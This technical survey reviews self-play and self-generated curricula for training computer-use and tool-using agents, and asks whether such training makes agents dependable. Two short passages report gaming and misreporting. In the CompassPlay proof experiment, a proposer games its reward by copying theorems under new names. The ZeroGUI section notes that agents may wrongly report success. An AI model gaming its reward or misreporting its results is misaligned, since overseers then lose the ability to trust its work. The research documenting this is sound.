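Explorer-Zero beat the other self-play methods on every benchmark. On AppWorld, it scored within three points of a model trained on human-written tasks, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. The gap was wider on ALFWorld (about 11 points) and ScienceWorld (about 7). These scores count each task separately, and agents succeed less often when they must complete every variant of a task.

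Agreement still helped despite its weaknesses. The adapted R-Zero, which uses it, nearly doubled the untrained agent's score on AppWorld, although it helped much less on ALFWorld.

Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks gave the best result in all three environments, so self-play seems useful even where people have already written tasks. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because these agents had 200 steps of self-play before their 150 steps on human-written tasks.

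Liu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method. A one-shot proposer writes a task from a description of the environment without exploring, and the solver's most common final state serves as the check. An interactive proposer explores and carries out the task but records no subtasks.

| Version | ALFWorld (familiar rooms) | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot proposer | 59.29 | 4.80 | 29.46 |
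| Interactive proposer | 65.71 | 24.70 | 45.83 |
| Interactive proposer with subtasks | 84.29 | 42.92 | 59.67 |

On ScienceWorld, the one-shot version scored below the untrained model's 7.03%, so practice on badly made tasks can be worse than no practice. Exploration helped everywhere, most on ScienceWorld and AppWorld. Subtasks then added 14 to 19 points. On AppWorld, the benefit came mainly from the most complex tasks, while simple ones improved little. Recording subtasks changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

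In AppWorld, the share of the proposer's tasks that involved several apps fell from 27% to 18% during training, even though the steps within each task came to depend on one another more.

Explorer-Zero needs an environment it can reset, with states it can record and compare, which rules out most live websites. Virtual desktops can be reset, but comparing two of them is harder than comparing two small databases. For example, two equally good versions of a letter will have different text, so a system for desktops would need a way to identify which differences matter.

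### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A difficulty reward gives the same score to all tasks with the same solve rate, regardless of how useful they are. A solver might succeed in half of its attempts at a word puzzle and in half of its attempts at a spreadsheet task, but only the spreadsheet task would help with office work.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates how much a task would teach by comparing gradients. For a task with a known solution, the gradient gives the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters to make that solution more likely. CompassPlay calculates one gradient, g, for the proposed task and another, g_ref, for a set of reference problems that represent the skill the researchers want. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

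(g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the reference gradient were (3, 4). A task with gradient (4, 3) would get a reward of 24/25 = 0.96, while a task with gradient (4, −3) would get 0, even if the solver completed both tasks equally often.

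A small training step on the proposed task should reduce the model's error on the reference problems in proportion to the dot product g · g_ref. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients prevents the proposer from raising its reward just by choosing tasks with large gradients. Only tasks that the solver sometimes completes and sometimes fails can earn this reward.

In a coding experiment, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The table gives average accuracy after training.

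| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.63% | 40.54% |
| Solver only | 55.01% | 48.03% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.91% | 47.72% |
| CompassPlay | 58.41% | 50.37% |

Training the proposer with the difficulty reward did not improve the mathematics score over training only the solver, although the solver-only figures come from a single run. CompassPlay improved both scores, but its mathematics results varied by almost three points between runs, about as much as its lead. Its reference problems were also mathematical, which gave it an advantage in mathematics.

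CompassPlay needs more computing per step than Absolute Zero's reward, but when each had 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay scored about one point higher in coding and 0.7 points higher in mathematics. It used far less computing than SOAR, an earlier method that trains a copy of the solver on each group of proposed tasks to see how much the copy improves. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

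In an experiment with mathematical proofs, the proposer exploited this reward by copying theorems under new names. It was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved, with that proof as the reference, so copying the theorem was the easiest way to match the reference. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share below 0.5% later in training. With that correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150, however, the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 theorems. The comparison used one run of each method.

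### Generating the environment too

If the available software limits which tasks a proposer can invent, a model could generate the practice environment as well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train one model to simulate an environment for another. The simulator writes each task with its context, its tools and a way to score the answer. Its reward is

exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

where p is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from one half. Guo and colleagues also show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half.

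The agent completed 13.8% of the simulator's tasks at first. Its success rate then rose and mostly stayed between 40% and 60%, even as the tasks called for longer answers. Its average score on five outside benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, including a rise from 7.0 to 41.8 on a test of calling software functions but only from 14.3 to 16.6 on travel planning. GenEnv scored 54.5 on ALFWorld, but Guo and colleagues split the tasks into single steps and scored each one, so the result isn't comparable with Explorer-Zero's 85.07.

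Adapting the tasks to the agent seems to matter more than having many of them. GenEnv scored 0.458 on a validation test, slightly above the 0.438 from training on 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the model write whole environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a starting state, responds to the agent's actions and calculates the reward. Some are puzzle games, while others simulate business tools backed by a database. The same model then plays in them.

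The model also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward as designer depends partly on how much the hint helps:

average score with the hint − average score without it

If the agent does well only with the hint, the environment is solvable but the agent still has something to learn. If it does well either way, the environment is too easy. If it fails either way, the environment is too hard or broken. In one puzzle, the average score rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it. A solve rate alone could not have shown that this puzzle was solvable. The hint gap makes up 40% of the final reward. The other 60% depends on how close the agent's success rate without the hint is to the 40–60% range.

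SPADE's 30-billion-parameter model trained on the games and raised its average on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. The best fixed set of environments brought the same model to 53.0. Several experiments tested which parts of the method were necessary:

| Version | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| No outside documents | 53.5 |
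| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Designer untrained and without memory | 40.5 |

The outside documents, such as science textbooks and web pages, give the designer new subjects. Without them, the designer produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. In the last row, practice on self-made tasks again left a model worse than it started.

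Even in the full system, only about a third of the environments the designer produced late in training were useful. An environment counted as useful if the agent succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time.

The tool environments helped most on tests that resembled them. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks also involve several calls to tools that share a database, but only 3.6 on τ²-bench, a test of customer service. Practice for a computer-use agent would therefore probably require realistic graphical applications, which take far more code than a puzzle. Liu, Yu and colleagues note that SPADE can't produce an environment more complex than its model can write.

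## What has self-play achieved on real screens?

Training on practice tasks written by models has made small open agents much better at particular programs. In the best case, an agent's average score on five desktop programs tripled, but only to 34.5%. No published system appears to run the whole self-play loop on full desktop or browser tasks. In every system described here that writes such tasks, the task writer stays fixed while the agent learns.

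### How much of the loop do these systems contain?

In the simplest systems, a fixed model writes a set of tasks and gets no feedback on the agent's results. In an adaptive curriculum, the task writer is also fixed, but it receives the agent's results and writes harder or easier tasks in response. In full task-setting self-play, training changes the task writer as well as the agent, as in Explorer-Zero's text and code environments.

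Many systems that researchers call self-evolving don't write their own tasks. For example, *UI-Voyager* (2026), an agent for Android phones, trains on more than 7,000 variations of the tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark. Jiang lists 17 self-evolving methods for graphical interfaces and websites. Thirteen use a fixed set of tasks, and three of those choose among the tasks based on the agent's results. The other four generate new goals.

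Two of these four, SEAgent and ACuRL, are adaptive curricula. A third, SkillWeaver, has GPT-4o propose skills for a website and save them as small programs, but doesn't train any model. The fourth, SCALE, comes closest to a trained proposer. In one role, its model picks the website actions whose outcomes it is least certain of, and in another, it predicts the next screen. Training improves the model in both roles, but it chooses single actions, not whole tasks such as booking a room.

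Researchers have trained models to propose tasks for related problems. In *SearchMaster* (2026), one model writes questions from a collection of documents and also learns to answer them, but it searches the collection without operating a browser. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) plan a phone agent that sets its own curriculum, but so far they have validated only the first stage, reinforcement learning on phones.

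### Fixed task writers

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, May 2025) automated both the tasks and the rewards. A vision-language model looks at a starting screenshot and some example tasks, then writes several new tasks at once. Some are deliberately impossible, so that the agent practises reporting failure. A model then judges each attempt from all its screenshots, and the system combines several verdicts by vote. The judge doesn't see the agent's messages, because an agent may wrongly report success.

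ZeroGUI raised UI-TARS-7B's OSWorld score by 14% and Aguvis-7B's by 63%, both in relative terms. For an agent that starts at 18%, a 14% relative gain is only 2.5 points. In a second stage, the agent also practises on the benchmark's own tasks. It gets only the judge's verdicts there, not the correct results, but its final score still partly measures how well it adapted to the test.

AutoPlay and AgentSynth, also from 2025, put more work into making tasks realistic. According to Liu and colleagues, AutoPlay explores an application before writing tasks, then has a model check them and filters them by whether an agent can complete them, while AgentSynth has an agent carry out a series of subtasks and combines them into one longer task. AgentSynth's procedure resembles Explorer-Zero's, but it doesn't use the subtasks to reward partial progress, and both AgentSynth and AutoPlay rely on fixed,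 prompted models to write the tasks.

A fixed task writer can still be useful. CUA-Gym's AI-written tasks helped raise one model's OSWorld-Verified score to 72.6%. None of the adaptive systems below has reached a comparable score, although they started from weaker models.

### SEAgent

In *SEAgent* (August 2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues wanted an agent to learn to use programs without human examples. Their system uses three models. The agent is UI-TARS-7B-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the tasks. The judge, called the World State Model, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers trained for this role.

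In LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, practice begins with a description of the opening screen. The task writer uses it to produce simple tasks such as "add a rectangle". When the agent adds one, a panel appears with settings for colour, width and transparency. The judge describes the panel, and the task writer records it in a guidebook for the program. Later tasks include adding a green rectangle, or a red one with 50% transparency. The agent trained in three phases, after which its gains levelled off. It made roughly 560 to 980 attempts per program in all.

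The judge reads every screenshot in an attempt and identifies the first mistake. If the ninth of 12 actions was the first wrong one, the first eight count as correct and the ninth as an error. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions like the correct ones, and a click earns more reward the closer it lands to the recorded position. A separate penalty makes the agent less likely to repeat the error. Standard GRPO would have penalized all 12 actions equally.

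Sun and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld's tasks for five programs and averaged the results of three runs. The programs were Impress, the word processor Writer, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC and the code editor VS Code.

| Training | Average over five programs |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| One specialist agent per program | 32.2% |
| One agent practising on all five programs | 30.6% |
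| One agent imitating the specialists | 27.9% |
| The same agent after further practice on all five | 34.5% |

The last two rows show what the researchers call specialist-to-generalist training. They collected 3,500 successful attempts from the five specialists, trained a new UI-TARS-7B model to imitate them, and then let it practise on all five programs. The new model beat each specialist at that specialist's own program. The comparison covered only programs the model had practised on, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse at other software.

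The quality of the judge mattered most. The next table shows success on VS Code.

| Judge | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| – | None | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, not trained as a judge | Imitation of actions judged correct | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, not trained as a judge | GRPO | 11.6% |
| World State Model | Imitation of actions judged correct | 23.2% |
| World State Model | GRPO | 34.8% |
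| World State Model | GRPO with a penalty for errors | 37.7% |

Practice with the untrained judge left the agent slightly worse. When that judge evaluated whole attempts on office and professional software, only about 26% of the attempts it passed had succeeded. The figure for the World State Model was 69%, almost the same as for GPT-4o.

"Without human annotations" applies only to the five new programs, because the World State Model's training depended on human work. The model was trained on 860 attempts at OSWorld's tasks for the Chrome browser. GPT-4o labelled the attempts, and the researchers kept only the labels that agreed with OSWorld's own checks.

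The guidebook helped mainly with unfamiliar software. Sun and colleagues compared it with NNetNav, a method that explores first and then writes instructions to fit what the agent did. On VS Code, the two methods scored within about three points of each other. On Celestia, an astronomy program, the agent scored 9.1% with the guidebook and 0% with NNetNav. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Qwen2.5-72B as the task writer, the Celestia scores rose to 12.1% and 5.1%, respectively. NNetNav tended to produce many similar tasks, which matters more when the task writer doesn't already know what a program can do.

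### ACuRL

A practised agent can still fail when its software changes. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (first published in February 2026), Xue, Liao and colleagues moved an agent's spreadsheet tasks to other versions of LibreOffice, to Windows and to a smaller screen. Its success rate fell by up to 51% in relative terms. Their method, ACuRL, lets an agent adapt to a particular environment by practising there.

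The agent begins by exploring the program freely. It then looks through documents, slides or emails that the researchers collected from the web, without changing them. GPT-5 uses the records of both to write 256 tasks for each round of training. After each round, the agent attempts every task eight times, and GPT-5 adjusts the next set:

- **Above 70% success:** it adds steps or required skills.
- **Between 30% and 70%:** it writes tasks that need similar skills in different situations.
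- **Below 30%:** it breaks the task into simpler ones.

People checked 144 of the tasks and found 94% valid. Most of the others were ambiguous, lacked information or required something the program couldn't do.

A separate judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. It lists the task's requirements, compares the initial and final states, and must cite a screenshot or action as evidence for each requirement. Its verdicts matched people's on 93.7% of 288 attempts sampled during training. ACuRL gives one reward to a whole attempt. Xue and colleagues argue that training on single steps, as SEAgent does, misses the exploration and self-correction that can develop over a longer sequence.

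Two open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, were tested on six programs. Practice in one program raised the success rate in that program by 3 to 29 percentage points. In Impress, for example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B went from 31.1% to 40.7%.

The Impress experiments also show how much the changing curriculum contributed. All three versions below trained for the same number of steps.

| Tasks used for training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
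|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the agent's results | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New tasks each round, not adapted | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| First round's tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

An agent that kept practising the same tasks ended only 1.5 points above its starting score. The gain was 5.3 points with fresh tasks and 9.6 with fresh tasks matched to the agent's ability. This is good evidence for adapting tasks to the agent, although it comes from one program.

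#### Were old skills kept?

ACuRL tested this directly by having agents learn several programs in sequence. The next table shows both models' results as they learned Impress, then the mathematics program KAlgebra, then the spreadsheet program Calc. The average also covers Writer, Celestia and the email program Thunderbird, none of which either model had practised on at this point.

| Model and training so far | Impress | KAlgebra | Calc | Average of six |
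|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, untrained | 31.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| After Impress | 40.7% | 12.9% | 5.9% | 23.9% |
| Then KAlgebra | 36.7% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 25.1% |
| Then Calc | 33.9% | 16.1% | 6.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 27.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| After Impress | 39.2% | 17.2% | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| Then KAlgebra | 35.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 29.0% |
| Then Calc | 35.4% | 22.6% | 19.7% | 29.8% |

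Xue and colleagues conclude that the agents learned without catastrophic forgetting, the collapse of earlier skills. The averages support this, but UI-TARS-1.5 lost about 70% of its Impress gain while learning the other two programs, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost about a third. After learning two more programs, Celestia and Writer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.3% on Impress and 31.7% on average.

Most of UI-TARS-1.5's overall improvement came from programs it had never practised on. Its score on Thunderbird, for example, rose from 35.5% to 51.1%, while its score on Calc barely changed even though it had practised there. The agent may have learned general habits, such as avoiding redundant actions, more than facts about particular programs. Training also left about 80% of the model's parameters effectively unchanged, which may help explain why it kept its earlier skills.

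Practice also helped when the software had changed, with relative gains of up to 145% on Calc. But the two models started at only 6.5% and 15.3% on the standard version of Calc, so even a large relative gain can amount to a few points. Jiang notes that the agent had to train on the new version or operating system to get this benefit.

### Proposing where to click

Some work uses the word "proposer" for a different job. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to propose several places to click and then, as a critic, to rank them and choose one. The method, CoPC, draws the proposals on the screenshot as numbered markers for the critic to compare. The tasks come from existing datasets with labelled click positions, so the model doesn't create its own practice tasks.

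The two roles train each other. The proposer is rewarded for making accurate suggestions and for spreading them out, and the critic for ranking them correctly. Spread gets more weight in the proposer's reward as the critic improves, because varied suggestions are useful only if the critic can pick the right one. Harder suggestions then give the critic better practice. When the researchers replaced these changing weights with fixed ones, average accuracy in their test fell from 67.3% to 57.5%.

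On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of clicking on crowded professional screens, CoPC raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 50.1% to 58.7%. Much of this kind of gain comes from reinforcement learning in general. With a smaller model, ordinary GRPO reached 53.4% and CoPC reached 56.4%. Better clicking also prevents only a small share of the failures on long tasks, which come mostly from poor judgement.

### Comparison with commercial models

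The table collects the main results. The last column gives the best commercial model that the same researchers included on the same test.

| System | First published | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | May 2025 | UI-TARS-7B | OSWorld | – | 14% relative gain | – |
| ZeroGUI | May 2025 | Aguvis-7B | OSWorld | – | 63% relative gain | – |
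| SEAgent | August 2025 | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Five OSWorld programs | 11.3% | 34.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.7% |
| SEAgent | August 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Three OSWorld programs | 34.6% | 38.8% | – |
| SEAgent | August 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Four scientific programs | 7.2% | 16.7% | – |
| ACuRL, three programs in sequence | February 2026 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Six programs | 19.5% | 25.9% | – |
| ACuRL, five programs in sequence | February 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Six programs | 22.0% | 31.7% | – |
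| CoPC | 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro (clicking only) | 50.1% | 58.7% | Seed-1.5-VL, 60.9% |

SEAgent's 7-billion-parameter agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 15 on a test covering five programs. That is impressive for its size, but it had practised on those programs, and people score 74.5% on the same tasks. Stronger agents also existed by then. Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 43.9% on all of OSWorld-Verified, and ComputerRL, whose model was only slightly larger than SEAgent's, reached 48.1% on OSWorld in August 2025.

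ACuRL is further behind the best models of its time. Its best average score was 31.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the first half of 2026, scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified. The two figures aren't directly comparable because ACuRL's tests include scientific programs and tasks from other benchmarks. But even on Impress, an ordinary office program, ACuRL's best score was only about 41%.

### Would stronger models gain as much?

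SEAgent's results suggest that a better starting model benefits less from its training, at least on familiar software. With the weaker UI-TARS-7B-DPO, specialist training added 15 to 25 points in GIMP, Impress and Writer. With UI-TARS-1.5, SEAgent added only 3 to 5 points in the same programs. Sun and colleagues suspect that UI-TARS-1.5 had already trained for OSWorld. On four scientific programs that were new to it, the gain was 7 to 11 points.

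A frontier model would also have to improve without help from a stronger model. The model that wrote SEAgent's tasks was ten times the size of its agent, and its judge learned from GPT-4o. ACuRL used GPT-5 to write tasks and mainly the smaller GPT-5-mini to judge the agent's attempts. Xue and colleagues reply that GPT-5 can't navigate graphical interfaces, so it can't be the source of the agent's new skills. That argument is weak, because an agent based on GPT-5 has succeeded in over half of its runs on OSWorld, so GPT-5 clearly contains a good deal of knowledge about desktop tasks. Their finding that the agent still improved substantially when the open model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the tasks is more persuasive.

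Task length is another obstacle. SEAgent's test tasks take a human expert fewer than 20 steps, and ACuRL limited its agents to 25, but workflows in OSWorld 2.0 can take hundreds. For tasks that long, a task writer would have to invent a realistic situation with many connected files and messages, and a judge would have to follow hundreds of actions without missing an error.

Self-set practice may be more useful to a strong model in software it has rarely seen, such as a company's internal tools. Xue and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 scored 37% on OSWorld but only 10% on ScienceBoard, a later set of tasks in scientific programs. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but no model can be trained on every private program. Even a modest gain in such programs could be worthwhile if the agent can practise in a copy that it can safely reset.

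There is no public evidence that self-play caused the frontier models' gains in computer use. The labs may use it, but OpenAI, for example, hasn't described GPT-6 Astra's practice tasks, so Astra's scores aren't evidence for self-play.

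## Can self-play make agents dependable?

Self-play can probably make an agent more consistent at tasks it already completes some of the time, but the published methods are poorly suited to eliminating its last few failures. They favour tasks of medium difficulty, so the agent gets little practice at tasks it already does well. No published experiment appears to measure how self-play changes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

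### The case for self-play

Agents could become much more consistent at tasks they can already complete some of the time. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that change records in real products through software tools. Kimi K3 completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58.8% all three times (its pass^3 score). If training made it complete the first group of tasks every time, its pass^3 would rise by about 29 percentage points.

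Self-play could supply the varied practice that agents need to become dependable. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained an agent with reinforcement learning on only 32 OSWorld tasks. The agent's reward on those tasks rose steadily, but its accuracy on validation tasks barely changed. In self-play, a proposer model could write thousands of tasks for any program that a training system can reset.

Practice also teaches an agent to recover from its own errors. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a small model and its trained version into the same situations just after a wrong action. In a simple grid game, the trained version succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the original. On coding tasks, the trained version succeeded 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%.

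Imitation seems to teach agents to explore less than reinforcement learning does. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compared the two on tool use. When a tool redirected the agent instead of answering, agents trained by reinforcement learning kept looking for another way, while agents trained by imitation almost stopped exploring.

However, a model can get better at recovering from mistakes without making fewer of them. In ordinary situations, the trained model in Zhu and colleagues' study chose the better action less than half the time (42.8% in the game and 46.8% in coding). During training on the coding tasks, the quality of its individual steps fell even as it completed more tasks. Its advantage also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when it had few turns to repair its errors.

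An agent like this could edit a spreadsheet well, because it can correct a wrong entry, but it might be no safer than before at sending payments. Zhu and colleagues got better results by varying the number of turns allowed during training, which also reduced the decline in performance on single steps. None of these recovery experiments used a screen or tasks the agent set for itself.

### New abilities or more consistent ones?

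Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. The debate began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025), which found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Learning from a stronger model's answers, however, could add new abilities.

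In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Training can make a model more reliable on some problems while leaving it unable to solve others. Suppose it raises the model's single-attempt success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Before training, the model had a 73% chance of solving the second problem at least once in 64 attempts, and now it has none. Someone who needs the first problem solved every week still gains a great deal and loses almost nothing.

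Training may change the model only slightly. On competition mathematics, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recovered 85% to 100% of the gain from training by replacing fewer than 5% of the tokens.

Several replies argue that training can do more than this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are a special case, because an agent can use what it learns in one step to choose the next. They trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version answered correctly at least once.

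| Type of question | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities on tasks like those in the last row, but the evidence is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model never did, while the untrained model solved one that the trained model never did. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, with a split of nine questions to one. On a single attempt, the trained and untrained models did about equally well on these questions, so training had not made the agent noticeably more consistent.

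Zhu and colleagues also found that trained agents stayed ahead of the original model on four benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. The sceptical view therefore seems to hold better for mathematics than for agents. But the sceptical view is more encouraging for someone who wants dependable work because, if it is right, training turns occasional success into frequent success.

Even so, the gap in Kimi K3's results describes only the current model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, doesn't predict or limit what a model can do after training.

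### Repeated success before and after training

Training can raise an agent's average success rate while barely changing its chance of succeeding every time. If training raises the success rate on a task from 30% to 50%, the agent's chance of eight successes in a row is still only 0.4%. To show that training makes agents dependable, researchers would have to measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, before and after training.

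The closest published test comes from Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to handle airline customers' requests and tried several ways of rewarding it. They then tested it four times on each of 50 new tasks. The last column shows the chance that one success is followed by three more.

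| Training | Single-run success | All four runs succeed | Chance of repeating a success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | – | – |
| Standard GRPO | 54.0% | 30.0% | 56% |
| Turn-by-turn GRPO, reward for the outcome only | 68.0% | 44.0% | 65% |
| The same, with rewards for each turn chosen by intuition | 54.0% | 28.0% | 52% |
| The same, with rewards for each turn based on data | 69.5% | 53.0% | 76% |

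For the last version, the researchers measured which actions were associated with success. Looking up information was equally common in successful and failed attempts, so they stopped rewarding it. Compared with rewarding only the outcome, the last version raised the average by just 1.5 points but raised the share of tasks completed all four times by nine points. The design of the reward may therefore affect consistency more than the average suggests, although nine points is only four or five tasks.

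Modecrua and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model succeeds in all four runs of a task. Its single-run success rate is 58%, so the four-run rate could be anywhere from 11% to 58%, and the experiment can't show whether training made the model more consistent.

The results for Explorer-Zero, the method in which the proposer carries out each task before setting it, compare an agent before and after self-play. AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, groups its test tasks into scenarios, each containing several variants of the same kind of request. Liu and colleagues report the share of tasks the agent completed and the share of scenarios in which it completed every variant.

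| Training | Tasks completed | Scenarios fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.15% | 8.04% |
| R-Zero, adapted | 47.32% | 25.00% |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 51.93% | 32.25% |
| Explorer-Zero without subtasks | 45.83% | 33.04% |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.67% | 39.29% |

Self-play multiplied the scenario score by almost five and the task score by less than two and a half. Part of this difference is expected, because an agent with a higher average will complete more full sets even if its successes are spread randomly. But the result shows that self-play can improve consistency across related tasks as well as the average score.

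The best agent still failed at least one variant in about six out of ten scenarios. Subtasks added 14 points to the task score but only six to the scenario score, so they may have done more to widen the range of tasks the agent could complete than to make it consistent. The scenario score measures success on variations of a request, while pass^k measures success on repeats of the same one, so the scenario score may be more useful for a weekly chore whose details change.

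### Why practice teaches little near 100%

Nobody appears to have run self-play up to near-perfect success, so this argument is based on the published formulas. Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward is 1 for a task that the solver completes half the time, 0.1 at a 95% solve rate and 0 at 100%. The proposer still earns its bonuses for subtasks and apps at 100%, but training compares proposals with one another, so it pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

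Other methods, such as ACuRL's adaptive curriculum for desktop programs, also avoid nearly solved tasks. In its experiments with mathematical proofs, *CompassPlay* gives no reward for proposals whose solve rate is above the 70th percentile of the batch.

This is a sensible way to teach new skills, but not to make an agent dependable. An agent that completes a weekly chore 95% of the time will fail at it two or three times a year, and the proposer gets little reward for setting that chore as practice.

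Keeping the chore in the practice set would help only slowly, because a group in which every attempt succeeds gives GRPO no training signal. The next table shows how often such groups would occur.

| Success rate | No failure in 8 rollouts | No failure in 64 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | almost 0% | 14 |
| 95% | 66% | 4% | 59 |
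| 99% | 92% | 53% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 2,995 |

Experiments confirm that the signal disappears in such groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. Comparing attempts contributed nothing to the updates, which came mainly from a term that keeps the model close to its original version.

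Training usually stays well below this range. *Qwen-CUA*'s average score on the training tasks was only about 0.64 at the end of its final round of reinforcement learning.

GRPO still gets a weak training signal when the success rate is near 100%. If one attempt in a group of eight fails, the failure gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each success about +0.38, so the failure has a strong effect. At a 99% success rate, only about one group in 13, or one per 104 rollouts, contains a failure to learn from. That may be practical for short tasks, but tasks that take hundreds of steps would need a lot of compute.

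Practising hard tasks might also make agents more dependable on easy ones. ACuRL's agents improved in programs they had never practised on, so skills do carry over. But those agents completed fewer than half of their tasks, and nobody has shown that the same effect would raise an agent's success rate from 95% to 99.9%.

### Training on the last failures

One remedy for unreliability is to reward the agent only when it succeeds in all of several runs. If its success rate on a task is p, its chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, and a small increase in p raises that chance by about k × pᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With k = 8, this multiplier is about 5.6 at a 95% success rate and 0.06 at 50%. The reward would give a task the agent completes 95% of the time about 90 times as much weight as one it completes half the time.

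*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses rewarding a model for at least one success in k attempts. This reward emphasises tasks the model rarely solves, and it can lower the model's success on a single attempt. Rewarding unbroken success could plausibly have the opposite effect, leading the agent to neglect tasks it can't yet do.

It also wouldn't make failures more frequent. At a 99% success rate, eight sets of eight runs would still have a 53% chance of containing no failures.

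*RiskPO* (2025) uses a related idea. It bundles several questions into one training unit and replaces the usual average reward with a risk-averse objective, which gives more weight to poor results. It was more accurate than GRPO in mathematics, coding and tasks with images, but higher accuracy doesn't show whether the model repeated its successes more often.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several other methods that deal with uninformative groups directly, including drawing replacement tasks, predicting which tasks to skip, and keeping a pool of difficult failures. Keeping a pool of failures is more promising than replacing or skipping tasks, which saves computing power but removes the nearly solved tasks an agent needs to practice to become dependable.

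A training system for computer use could go further and save the machine's entire state just before a rare failure. Suppose an agent places a duplicate order in one attempt out of 100, always because a page loads slowly and it clicks "Buy" again. If practice starts from the slow page, the agent might fail half the time, and it could learn from nearly every group of attempts. The system would need to find such moments, and the environment would need to let it restore them.

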